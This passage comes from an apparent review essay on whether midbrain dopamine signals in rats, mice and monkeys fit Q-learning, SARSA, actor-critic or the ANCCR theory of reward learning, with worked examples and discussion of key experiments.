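Hollon's doctoral dissertation, *Mesolimbic dopamine transmission during decisions involving cost-benefit tradeoffs* (2015), reviews the conflict and adds two later studies, from 2010 and 2012, that measured dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens and agree with Roesch's group. Hollon points out that all the studies found similar responses when only one option was available and when the animal chose the better of two. They differ only on trials where the animal chose the worse option.

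### Did the rats know what they were choosing?

Many commentators attribute the conflict to species or recording site, since Morris's group recorded from the substantia nigra of monkeys and Roesch's from the ventral tegmental area of rats. Hollon suggests that the rats' reasons for choosing the worse option may matter more. In the earlier example, with A worth 10 and B worth 4, a SARSA learner that knowingly takes B has an error of −1. If it takes B by mistake, thinking it is getting A, its error is +5, as under Q-learning. The error is also +5 if it takes B to explore and adds a bonus of 6 to B's value for the information it might gain. A rat that uses SARSA could therefore look like a Q-learner on the trials meant to distinguish the two.

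Hollon avoided this problem by making rats prefer the option that released less dopamine. One lever gave one food pellet for 4 presses, and the other gave four pellets but needed so many presses (between 32 and 128 in the first two experiments, depending on the rat) that the rats often chose the single pellet. A carbon-fibre electrode in the accumbens measured dopamine ten times a second. When only one lever was available, the light for four pellets triggered more dopamine release than the light for one, even in sessions where the rat preferred the single pellet. Dopamine release depended mostly on the size of the reward and little on the work required.

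When both levers were available and the rats chose the single pellet, dopamine release was the same as on trials that offered only the single pellet, and smaller than on trials that offered only the four pellets. This was true even when the lights came on five seconds before the levers, so the rats could not yet press. These rats were choosing what they wanted, so neither mistakes nor exploration explain the result.

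However, this result counts against Q-learning only if the brain picks the "best" option by the same values that dopamine release reflects. If another region takes effort into account and ranks the single pellet first, a dopamine signal for the best option would also be small on these trials. The result is weak evidence against the actor-critic too, because a critic's average lies close to the value of whatever the rat usually takes. To separate these accounts, Hollon examined choices of the less preferred lever and concluded that dopamine release reflects the value of the chosen option, as in SARSA.

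The experiment raises a different problem for every rule that bases choice on stored values. If the rats had chosen by the values reflected in dopamine release, then under softmax they would have favoured the four pellets. They did the opposite, so they must have used something else as well, at least to weigh effort.

Species can't fully explain the conflict, since Hollon's rats behaved like Morris's monkeys. Brain region can't fully explain it either, because Hollon and both later groups whose results agreed with Roesch's measured dopamine release in the accumbens.

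### Signals that form within a few trials

Overtraining is another possible explanation. Morris's monkeys had known their pictures for weeks, and no learning took place during the recordings. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, recorded dopamine neurons while two monkeys were still learning. In a first task without choices, 70 neurons responded to new pictures that predicted a large drop of juice (0.4 ml) with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, and a small drop (0.1 ml) otherwise. After the monkey had seen each picture about six times, the neurons' responses differed according to the probability of the large drop.

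In the choice task, the experimenters recorded 99 neurons while monkeys chose one of two pictures by looking at it. One picture was familiar and gave the large drop half the time. The other was new and gave the large drop with one of the same three probabilities. The experimenters replaced the new picture after about 50 trials. The monkeys tried the new picture on the first four or five trials, then chose the better picture about 75% of the time.

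The dopamine neurons' response to the pictures had two parts. The first, between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the pictures appeared, reflected novelty and faded as the new picture became familiar. The second, measured between 0.4 and 0.65 seconds, came to reflect value. By the fifth choice trial, this second part was larger when the monkey was about to choose the better picture than when it was about to choose the worse one. The difference emerged about 0.13 seconds before the eyes moved. So dopamine responses can reflect the upcoming choice after very little training, although only 11 of the 99 neurons showed the effect clearly individually.

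The response also depended on the value of the rejected picture. When a monkey took the familiar picture, whose value it knew well, the response was larger if the other picture had a low value than if it had a high one. The value of the chosen picture minus the value of the unchosen one accounted for 91% of the variation in the average response, compared with 65% for the chosen value alone. In the example with A and B, this relative value would be +6 for taking A and −6 for taking B. Q-learning, SARSA and a critic would not compute these values.

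But an ordinary SARSA error could produce some of this. Each pair of pictures stayed in use for about 50 trials, long enough for a monkey to learn how good the current block was. The familiar picture yielded 0.25 ml on average. If the new one yielded 0.325 ml, the monkey would start each trial expecting more than 0.25 ml, so taking the familiar picture would give a negative error. If the new one yielded only 0.175 ml, the monkey would start each trial expecting slightly less than 0.25 ml, and the same choice would give a small positive error. The neurons are sensitive to the rejected picture, but they do not necessarily subtract its value at the moment of choice.

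Timing may explain more of the conflict than training does, because a SARSA signal cannot appear before the animal has decided. Until then, a learner can only predict the average value over the choices it might make. In the example, that average is 8.8, which would be hard to distinguish from the better option's value of 10 in noisy recordings. If the rats in Roesch's task were still undecided when the neurons fired, a critic's signal would have looked the same on all free-choice trials and close to the signal for the better well. The activity did *initially* reflect the better option, which fits this explanation, but confirming it would require recordings that identify the moment of decision.

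### Dopamine neurons that also signal movement

Dopamine neurons differ, so the results could also depend on which ones an electrode samples. Morris and colleagues reasoned that the choice must come from elsewhere, partly because they took dopamine neurons to have no spatial or motor properties. Later work in mice found that some do have such properties. Dopamine neurons that send fibres to the dorsomedial striatum, the upper, inner part of the striatum, are more active when a mouse chooses the lever on the side opposite the recording.

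Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, tested whether prediction errors could explain these neurons' movement selectivity. Each side of the brain might compute errors only for movements to the opposite side. Since animals tend to choose what they value, such an error would usually be largest when the mouse chose the opposite side, and so would look like a movement signal.

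Mice chose between two levers, one of which paid off 70% of the time and the other 10%, with the better lever changing sides from time to time. An optical fibre measured light from a calcium marker that brightens when the neurons are active. The signal rose with the value of the chosen lever, whichever side it was on. If the errors had belonged to the opposite side, activity on trials when the mouse chose the near side should have been lowest when it valued that choice most. The signal was also stronger for choices of the opposite side. This preference reversed just after the lever press, when the mouse turned back toward the middle of the box for its reward, but the effect of value did not. Lee and colleagues concluded that the neurons carry two separate signals, one for value and one for the direction of movement.

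*The timing of action determines reward prediction signals* reports a similar result from identified dopamine neurons in mice that were learning about a cue for the first time. The neurons' activity was also the sum of a response to the cue and a response tied to the start of a movement.

Lee's result bears on the dispute about learning rules by adding a third species in which dopamine activity follows the chosen option. It also makes the evidence harder to use, because an experimenter who finds that dopamine activity differs between two choices has to show that the animal's movements did not cause the difference. A neuron in the striatum that receives both signals at once would also have to separate them before it could learn from the error alone, and none of the three rules addresses how it would do this.

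### Better and worse than expected

The rules agree that the errors that follow an outcome should count equally whether the result is better or worse than expected. Dopamine neurons seem badly suited to signaling worse results, because they fire slowly at rest and so have little room to fire less. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, recorded from monkeys that were learning by trial and error when to move their eyes for juice. The neurons' firing matched the latest reward minus a weighted average of earlier ones, which is the error in the delta rule, but only when the outcome was better than expected.

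A lopsided prediction error would distort what an animal learns. If an option pays 10 or 0 with equal chances, a balanced error makes its estimated value, V, settle around 5. If negative errors had only half their proper effect, V would settle at about 6.7, where 10 − V equals half of V. With no negative errors, V would climb to 10.

Andrew Hart and colleagues measured dopamine release, rather than firing, in the nucleus accumbens of rats choosing between uncertain rewards. They reported in 2014 that release rose with positive prediction errors and fell symmetrically with negative ones. Release at one spot comes from the fibres of many neurons, and the fibre endings partly regulate it themselves, so the findings on release and firing can both be right. The receiving cells respond to release, which represents both kinds of error well enough for any of the learning rules.

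### The search for stored action values

Unlike an actor-critic, SARSA and Q-learning require stored action values. The striatum is the obvious place to look for them because many dopamine fibres end there.

The best-known evidence that striatal neurons encode action values comes from a 2005 study by Kazuyuki Samejima and colleagues, who recorded from monkeys as they turned a handle left or right for reward. In some blocks of trials, one action had a 10% or 90% probability of reward while the other stayed at 50%. In other blocks, the two actions were swapped. While the monkey waited to move, the activity of more than a third of the recorded striatal output neurons tracked the value of one action but not the other, as expected of action-value neurons. Fewer neurons tracked the difference between the two values or the choice itself. Other laboratories found similar neurons in rats, and by the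 2010s most researchers considered it settled that the striatum encodes action values.

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) disputed the evidence that striatal neurons represent action values. They searched the literature and concluded that every study they found was susceptible to at least one of two statistical faults.

### How a drifting neuron passes for an action-value neuron

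The standard analysis fits Q-learning to the animal's choices to estimate the value of each of the two actions on every trial. A regression then tests whether a neuron's spike count rises or falls with each value. This gives a *t*-value for each action, which is the estimated effect divided by its expected random error. A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if *t* is above about 2 or below about −2 for exactly one of the actions. A neuron unrelated to either value has a 5% chance of meeting that threshold for each action, so just under 10% of unrelated neurons should be wrongly counted as action-value neurons.

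That calculation assumes that trials are independent, and they are not. A learned value is a running average of past rewards, so it changes little from one trial to the next. Many neurons also fire gradually faster or slower over a session, as the animal tires or becomes less thirsty, or for no known reason. Two series that change slowly will often rise together, or move in opposite directions, by chance. The regression treats a hundred trials on which both are high as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, when they amount to little more than one coincidence.

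A standard approximation shows how much difference this makes. If two unrelated series each correlate with their own previous values at *a* and *b*, and the correlation fades steadily over time, the variance of the correlation between them is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor of

(1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

When a and b are both 0.9, this is about 9.5, so 174 trials carry as much information as 18 independent ones. The true random error is then about three times the value used in the test, and an unrelated neuron will pass the threshold of 2 for a given action about half the time instead of 5%.

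Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein demonstrated the fault using neurons that could not have encoded the values in question. They simulated neurons whose firing rates changed by a small random amount on every trial, and paired them with the action values of unrelated simulated learners. They then did the same with real recordings from unrelated experiments.

| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
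|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do follow one action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons that drift at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Rat nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, paired with unrelated simulated values | 43% |

Published figures for the striatum ranged from about 10% to 40%, depending on how strict the threshold was. Longer experiments don't solve the problem. Just as many neurons passed when the simulated sessions were twice as long, because extra trials increase the test's statistical power without removing the drift.

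As a remedy, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from all the other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match its own session unusually well, whereas a drifting neuron should match other sessions about as often as its own. They applied this test to earlier recordings from the accumbens and the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure that receives signals from it. The standard analysis had classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, but 3.6% passed the new test.

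This does not prove that the neurons held no action values. The stricter test detected only 29% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value. The recordings also came from the lower part of the striatum, where action-value neurons had always been rarer. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not run the test on Samejima's recordings from the upper part because the raw data were not public.

### Values or preferences?

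The other fault does not depend on neurons drifting. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that has no action values. It stores one number, its leaning toward the first action, and adjusts that number after each rewarded or unrewarded choice. They simulated neurons whose firing followed the learner's probability of choosing the first action, then ran the usual analysis as if the learner had used Q-learning. The analysis classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

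The error comes from treating a relation that is not statistically significant as absent. A preference for left over right rises with the value of left and falls with the value of right, so a preference neuron's activity is related to both values. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of the two relations is significant because the other is too weak to detect. This is the more damaging fault for working out which rule the brain uses, because the actor in an actor-critic stores preferences.

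To separate the two, the researcher can look at the sum of the action values and at their difference. The covariance of the sum and the difference is

Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

which is zero if the experimenter arranges for both values to vary equally. A preference neuron should then follow only the difference, and a neuron for the value of the whole situation only the sum. An action-value neuron should follow both. To deal with drift as well, the experimenter has to mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, mark each combination with a colour, and test the neurons against the actual probabilities once the animal has learned them. In simulations of this design, 32% of true action-value neurons passed and only 5% of preference neurons did.

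One earlier experiment had met part of this demand. In *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2012) let monkeys choose between a small and a large amount of juice, with dots around each target showing how long the juice would take to arrive. Of 93 neurons in the caudate nucleus, part of the upper striatum, 24 tracked the difference between the values of left and right, even after accounting for the choice itself. Slow drift does not explain this result, because the values changed unpredictably from one trial to the next. A stored preference still might. The monkeys could also read each value off the screen, so they did not have to learn what an action was worth by trial and error.

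### The reply

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed their earlier recordings from 27 rats that ran through a maze and turned left or right for water. To measure the problem in their data, they first simulated unrelated neurons whose firing drifted about as much as that of the real ones. This drift was small, with a neuron's spike count correlating on average at only about 0.2 with its count on the previous trial. A little over 10% of the simulated neurons passed the standard analysis at a threshold that should have let through 5%, so the problem was present but much smaller than in the random-drift simulations.

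They then applied four corrections to the real neurons. Two replaced the rat's behaviour, one with behaviour from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done, and the other with sessions simulated from the fitted learning model. The other two replaced the spikes with artificial series that drifted as much as the originals but at different times. With three of the four methods, more neurons followed action values than expected by chance in every region tested except the outer part of the upper striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer such neurons, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

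Shin and colleagues argue that this last test is too strict for their experiments. The better side switched at the start of every block, and the blocks were about 40 trials long, so the values in one session often rose and fell in step with those in another. The activity of a true action-value neuron would then also match the values from many of the wrong sessions. This is a fair point, and it may partly explain why so few neurons passed the original test, which also used recordings made in blocks.

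The reply is weaker on preferences. Depending on the region, 26% to 63% of the rat neurons that followed an action value also followed the sum of the two values, and 13% to 43% also followed the difference. In any region, at most 23% followed an action value but neither the sum nor the difference. Neurons in the accumbens and most of the frontal areas represented sums and differences more strongly than the values of single actions. Shin and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry mixtures of all these quantities in varying proportions.

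A Q-learner could use a mixture of this kind, because a cell that receives both signals could add half of the sum to half of the difference to get the value of one action. Shin and colleagues, however, use the sum as a proxy for the value of the situation and the difference as a proxy for the animal's preference, which are the two things that an actor-critic stores. They make a good case that drift did not create all the value signals in the striatum, but they do not show that the brain keeps a separate value for each action.

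### From a signal to an update rule

Most of the recordings suggest that dopamine responses reflect the value of the chosen option, which favours SARSA over Q-learning. However, Niv and colleagues conceded that the prediction errors in Morris's fully trained monkeys apparently had no effect.

The dopamine signal also seems to leave out the learning rate used in the update. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, studied rats in a task where the typical size of the rewards changed without warning. The rats started new trials more quickly when rewards had been good, and these start times showed that they learned faster just after a change than later on. Dopamine release in the accumbens of 14 rats followed the size of the prediction error but was no greater for the same error when the rats were learning faster.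 Something other than dopamine release must set the learning rate, so two animals with identical dopamine signals could learn different amounts.

The tasks are also limited because, in nearly all of them, the options appeared regardless of what the animal had done before. According to the theory, the error at that moment should teach the animal about the earlier action that led to the options, but these tasks had no such action. Suppose instead that an earlier action leads to a choice between A, worth 10, and B, worth 4. The earlier action has a value of 10, the learning rate is 0.1, and the animal chooses B. Under SARSA, the error is 4 − 10 = −6, so the earlier action's value drops to 9.4. Under Q-learning, the error is 10 − 10 = 0, so the value stays at 10. An experimenter could look for that drop in the animal's next choice. If the drop occurred, a matching dip in dopamine would still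 be only a correlate of it until someone showed that preventing the dip also prevented the drop.

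## What happens when experimenters change dopamine or the timing of rewards

Few experiments change a dopamine signal and then record what the animal chooses. Most experiments that intervene use tasks without a choice, in which a cue comes on, a reward follows, and the experimenter measures dopamine and how much the mouse licks in anticipation. Such experiments can test whether dopamine carries a TD error, and even whether TD learning is the right theory, but they can't show whether the error trains the values of situations, a policy or Q-values.

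### Moving a mouse closer to its reward

Dopamine in the striatum often rises for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Some researchers took these ramps to mean that dopamine signals value itself, since value also rises as the reward gets nearer. *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019), from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, tested this interpretation. The experimenters put mice on a wheel in front of a virtual corridor with a drop of water at the end. The scene moved past at a fixed speed whether or not the mouse ran. On some trials it suddenly jumped forward, as if the mouse had been teleported.

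Suppose the water is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Places six, three and one steps away are then worth 5.3, 7.3 and 9. A jump from six steps away to one gives a TD error of 0.9 × 9 − 5.3 = +2.8, and a jump from three steps away to one gives 0.9 × 9 − 7.3 = +0.8. If dopamine signalled value, it would rise to the same level after both jumps, because both end in the same place.

The jumps produced bursts of activity in the dopamine fibres of the ventral striatum. After a long jump, the burst peaked at 2.25 times the height of the usual ramp, and after a short jump to the same place, at 1.35 times. When the experimenters froze the scene, the signal fell to baseline. The ramp rose higher when they doubled the scene's speed and stayed lower when they halved it, although the mouse reached the same goal. Jumps away from the reward produced brief decreases, as Uchida recounts in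 *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter.

This is strong evidence that dopamine follows changes in value, as a TD error does. It does not favour any of the three learning rules, because the mice had only one way to go, and all three rules give the same error when there is no choice.

The ordinary trials were harder to explain. In the example, a mouse moving one step at a time should have no prediction error, since 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. Yet dopamine ramped up in trained mice. Kim and colleagues reasoned that value might rise more and more steeply near the goal, so its rate of change would ramp up as dopamine did. Jumps of equal length did produce larger bursts nearer the reward, as this explanation requires.

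### Producing the error with light

The teleports changed what the mouse saw but did not show how its brain calculated an error from what it saw. In a preprint from the same laboratory, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) traced part of this calculation to a circuit using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

Experimenters first replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in part of the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. Mice smelled an odour, and the stimulation followed on 75% of trials. Over days of training, the odour began to trigger dopamine release, and release dipped when the expected stimulation did not come. Dopamine alone could therefore train the circuit to respond as it would to a cue for water, although the learned responses were only about 5% as large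 as the response to unexpected water.

The training had strengthened the odour responses of D1 neurons, one of the two main classes of output neuron in the striatum. These neurons behaved like a store of value, since they responded to the odour that predicted stimulation but not to the dopamine itself. Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that had not had the odour training. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the stimulation began, and their firing dipped when it stopped. If the stimulation started strongly and tapered off, they fired a burst and then fired below their normal rate.

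The dopamine neurons responded as if the circuit subtracted a slightly delayed copy of the D1 signal from the current one. During long, steady stimulation their firing settled below normal. A discounted TD error also turns negative when value stays at V and no reward comes, because the error is then γV − V and γ is less than 1. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ from these responses at 0.53 per second, so a reward loses almost half its value for each second of delay. At that rate a reward ten seconds away would be worth about 0.2% of an immediate one. They suggest that neurons with different discount factors combine to produce the less uniform discounting seen in animals' behaviour.

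A test with real water supported the same conclusion. When the experimenters silenced this part of the accumbens with a drug, dopamine neurons responded less to an odour that predicted water and much more to the water that followed it. Their response to unexpected water did not change. The mice seemed to predict the water less strongly after the odour, so its arrival was more surprising.

The experiment did not test whether this subtraction could produce Q-learning's errors. When options appear, a Q-learner's error adds the value of the best one, but its next error, after the choice, subtracts the value of the option taken. A circuit that subtracts a delayed copy of a single signal must subtract the same value it added. In the earlier example, an animal expects 5, sees options worth 10 and 4, and takes the worse one. If the D1 signal rose to 10 and then fell to 4 as the animal chose, dopamine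 would rise by 5 and then dip by 6. These errors would sum to −1, as they do under SARSA and an actor-critic, instead of Q-learning's +5. To produce Q-learning's errors, the dopamine neurons would need another input that cancelled the dip.

Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, said the case would be stronger if stimulation changed the animals' choices (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). He also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed.

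### Learning by looking back

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, in Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco, proposed a rival to the theory that dopamine is a TD error. They called their model ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. Namboodiri illustrates the idea in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* with a person who becomes ill after eating at a new restaurant. The person looks back for a likely cause, settles on the restaurant and avoids it from then on. They have learned that the restaurant predicts illness, but only by working back from the illness.

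TD learning updates its estimates at every moment, by asking how much reward is still to come. ANCCR updates the link between a cue and a reward only when something meaningful happens, such as the arrival of the reward. It then asks how often the cue had come before. That gives p(c | r), the probability of the cue given the reward. An animal that hears the cue needs the opposite probability, which the model gets from Bayes' rule:

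p(r | c) = p(c | r) × p(r) / p(c)

If a tone has sounded 100 times and an animal has received 50 rewards, 40 of them after the tone, then p(c | r) is 0.8. There have been half as many rewards as tones, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This is correct because 40 of the 100 tones were followed by a reward. The model also adjusts for how common the cue is overall, because a tone that sounds constantly will precede every reward by chance.

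In ANCCR, dopamine signals whether an event's learned links to other events make it meaningful enough to trigger this search through memory. After training, a cue for reward is meaningful, so it triggers dopamine release. Both theories therefore predict the classic recordings, in which the dopamine burst moves from the juice to the light. ANCCR in this form is further from Q-learning than an actor-critic is, because its basic quantities are links between events rather than values of actions.

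### The time between rewards

The theories disagree about how much an animal should learn from each reward. In a TD model, the researcher chooses the learning rate α, and nothing in the theory ties it to the time between rewards. In ANCCR, the learning rate depends on that time, because the two parts of the formula must cover the same stretch of past experience to give the right result. The ratio p(r)/p(c) is updated continuously, whereas p(c | r) changes only at rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, each one must therefore change p(c | r) by about ten times as much. For example, ten updates with a learning rate of 0.01 close 9.6% of the gap between an estimate and its target, and one update with a rate of 0.1 closes 10%.

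Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this in Namboodiri's laboratory. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received a drop of sugar water. The wait before the next tone differed between groups of mice, and the experimenters counted how many trials each mouse took to start licking when it heard the tone.

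| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With gaps of up to ten minutes between trials, mice took about an hour and a half to learn, however many rewards they received in that time. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute gaps and after 3.6 trials with ten-minute gaps. The rule failed with one-hour gaps, for which it predicted learning in 1.3 trials. No mouse can learn from less than one reward, so the rule had to fail at some longer gap, but it failed before its prediction fell below one trial.

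Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, so fewer daily rewards alone could not explain why the others learned faster. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning. Extra tones without a reward did not slow mice with ten-minute gaps. Two extra servings of chocolate milk between trials slowed them only slightly. They took 12 trials to learn, though the rule predicted about 27 if every kind of reward counted equally. The interval between rewards of the same kind seemed to be what mattered.

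The most surprising result came from mice with one-minute gaps that received sugar water after only half the tones. They needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice rewarded after every tone. Both groups heard roughly the same number of tones before they learned, so half of the second group's rewards apparently did not contribute to learning.

ANCCR fitted the licking data best, scoring 347 on a measure where lower is better. A TD model that allowed the time between trials to acquire value scored 446. A TD model whose learning rate rose with the interval between rewards came close to ANCCR, at 353, but it still needed somewhat more training time at longer gaps and failed to match the final size of the dopamine response. Burke and colleagues object that this adjustment is arbitrary, because nothing in TD learning explains why the rate should change. That is a fair criticism of the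 current theory, but the result is stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors.

Researchers also usually assume a fixed learning rate when they fit Q-learning to choices. If the rate depends on the time between rewards, an estimate from one task may not apply to another with a different pace. But Burke's mice made no choices, so we don't know whether the rule also applies to learning the value of actions.

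### Can either theory fail a test?

In his essay, Uchida responded to ANCCR by arguing that TD learning is a broad class of models and that Jeong's group had tested only simple versions of it. He argued that a convincing challenge would target something every version shares, such as the comparison of values at successive moments. The teleport experiment tested that comparison. Jeong's group reported that ANCCR reproduces the experiment's results, but Uchida examined the output of their code and concluded that it did not match the recordings.

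Uchida also pointed to the dips in dopamine when an expected reward fails to come. The dip is larger if the cue signaled a 90% chance of reward than if it signaled a 10% chance. A prediction error has this property automatically, whereas ANCCR needs additional assumptions. Burke and colleagues later found that the dips also pose a problem for TD learning. In mice rewarded half the time, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dips at the missing reward emerged only after 107. In a standard TD model, once a cue predicts reward, dopamine should dip when the reward fails to come. The delay is probably not just due to dips being small and hard to detect, because the response to the tone had reached 95% of its final size before the dips had reached half of theirs. A TD model that learns the timing of a reward later than the reward itself might still explain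 the delay.

In reply, Namboodiri criticizes this habit of repairing TD models. A TD model needs a list of states, the situations the animal distinguishes, but the theory doesn't specify them, so a researcher can almost always find some set of states that fits the data. Colleagues have told him that TD learning can't be falsified and should serve as a framework for thinking. He worries that the field will stop making progress if one version's success counts as a success for the whole family of models, while its failure counts only against that version.

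The difficulty is real, but ANCCR's supporters face it too. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice to associate a cue with reward and then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue, and it triggered less dopamine. Both effects were smaller when the extra rewards had their own cue. TD learning can explain this, because unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the original cue signals less of an improvement. A learner that only looks back should treat the two cases alike, because both kinds of extra reward lower the proportion of rewards that followed the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by proposing that mice generalise between cues, so that a reward after any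 cue helps to preserve the original link. This may be true, but it is another assumption added after the result.

Campbell's circuit has not settled the choice between the two theories. Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. This similarity makes the theories harder to tell apart by recording dopamine alone.

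### Why dopamine ramps

Namboodiri's main example of a repair to TD learning is its treatment of the dopamine ramp. If dopamine signals a prediction error and is high just before the reward on one trial, it should raise the value of the preceding moments, so the error should be smaller on the next trial. Lloyd and Dayan (2015) had already pointed out in *Tamping Ramping* that earlier events predict the ramp, so it should not count as an error. They suggested several ways to resolve this, including that the animal is uncertain about when it will act. Later versions of TD learning added other mechanisms, such as uncertainty about where the animal is.

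Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, tested which conditions produce dopamine ramps. Mice heard an eight-second tone before receiving sugar water. The tone either stayed the same or changed steadily in pitch, signalling how close the reward was. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped only when the pitch changed and the gap was short. The ramps appeared on the first day of these conditions and disappeared on the first day after the experimenters lengthened the gap. The same happened, but more gradually, when mice ran along a virtual corridor.

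ANCCR had predicted this. Under the theory, animals keep events in memory for less time when events are frequent. If memory is short, animals remember only the last part of the tone when the reward arrives, so the later pitches become more strongly linked to the reward than the earlier ones. Long gaps lengthen memory, so all the pitches become linked to the reward about equally strongly.

A proposal from 2026 keeps the prediction error and changes the values that go into it. It assumes that the brain has two estimates of value. One is stored and improves slowly through TD learning. The other is inferred from knowledge of how far away the goal is and what it holds, so it can change after one or two visits. The error uses both for the place the animal has reached, but only the stored one for the place it has left:

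δ = r + γ [ k V_inferred(s′) + (1 − k) V_stored(s′) ] − V_stored(s)

Here k is the weight on the inferred value. Suppose k is 0.5 and the animal in the teleport example already knows where the water is, but all its stored values are still zero. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.9 = 2.7 as it leaves the place six steps away, and 0.9 × 0.5 × 9 = 4.1 as it leaves the place two steps away. The error grows because the inferred value rises toward the goal while the stored value is still too low. In simulations, using inferred values this way also made the stored values improve faster.

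On this account, ramps should fade with practice. They do in some navigation experiments, and Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fit a simple dependence on the gap between trials. But in their own experiments, the ramps stayed stable over eight days and disappeared within a day when the gap changed, which the mixed-value account does not obviously explain. A direct test would be to silence the fibres from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons, the likely route for inferred values under this proposal.

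Dopamine ramps do not help identify the learning rule. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, a Q-learning model reproduced both the brief signals and the ramps seen in mice navigating a virtual environment. But the mixed-value model produces ramps using only state values. A Q-learner could use inferred values in the same way when calculating the value of the best next action, but it would then no longer be purely model-free.

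### Dopamine that teaches without value

All these accounts concern dopamine in the ventral striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail, or rear end, of the striatum. To get a reward, a mouse had to choose the left or right port according to whether the tones it heard in a burst were mostly high or mostly low.

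Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording, and hardly responded to reward. The response shrank as the mouse learned the task. It was also smaller if the mouse had made the same movement to the same sound the time before, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. Larger or smaller rewards than usual did not change it. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that it was an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it. A learning rule of this kind, for the action taken, is

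H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1 − H(s, a) ]

where H is the strength of the habit of taking action a in situation s. If H is 0.5, the error is 0.5, and once practice has raised H to 0.9 the error is only 0.1. The rule has no term for reward, so it strengthens a mistake as readily as a correct choice.

The experimenters then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice paired with stimulation. They were no more likely to make it on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine had reinforced the choice rather than simply pushed the mouse to one side. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no such effect. In a separate test with no sounds to guide the choice, the result was the opposite: stimulation in the ventral striatum drew mice to the port where they received it, but stimulation in the tail did not.

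A system that only repeats past choices can't discover which choice is rewarded. In simulations, a learner that used only action prediction errors stayed at chance. It first had to learn from an actor-critic, and once the actor-critic had begun to choose correctly, the habit system made learning faster. Results in mice were consistent with this sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and began to disrupt choices consistently only after mice were correct on more than 65% of trials.

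This matters for Q-learning because a practised mouse may choose the rewarded side without using a stored value. A Q-learning model fitted to its choices would still assign that side a high Q-value, unless the model also accounted for the tendency to repeat past choices. Greenstreet and colleagues chose an actor-critic for the value-based part of their model because it let the preferences for actions fade while the values of situations remained. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that action prediction errors could support off-policy learning, which includes Q-learning. An off-policy learner must track what the animal did separately from what it should have done, and action prediction errors carry information about what it did.

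Dopamine can also track prediction errors that involve neither reward nor movement. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Release in the accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting these cues before either cue had any connection with reward. The Q-learning error would be zero throughout this training because every value is zero.

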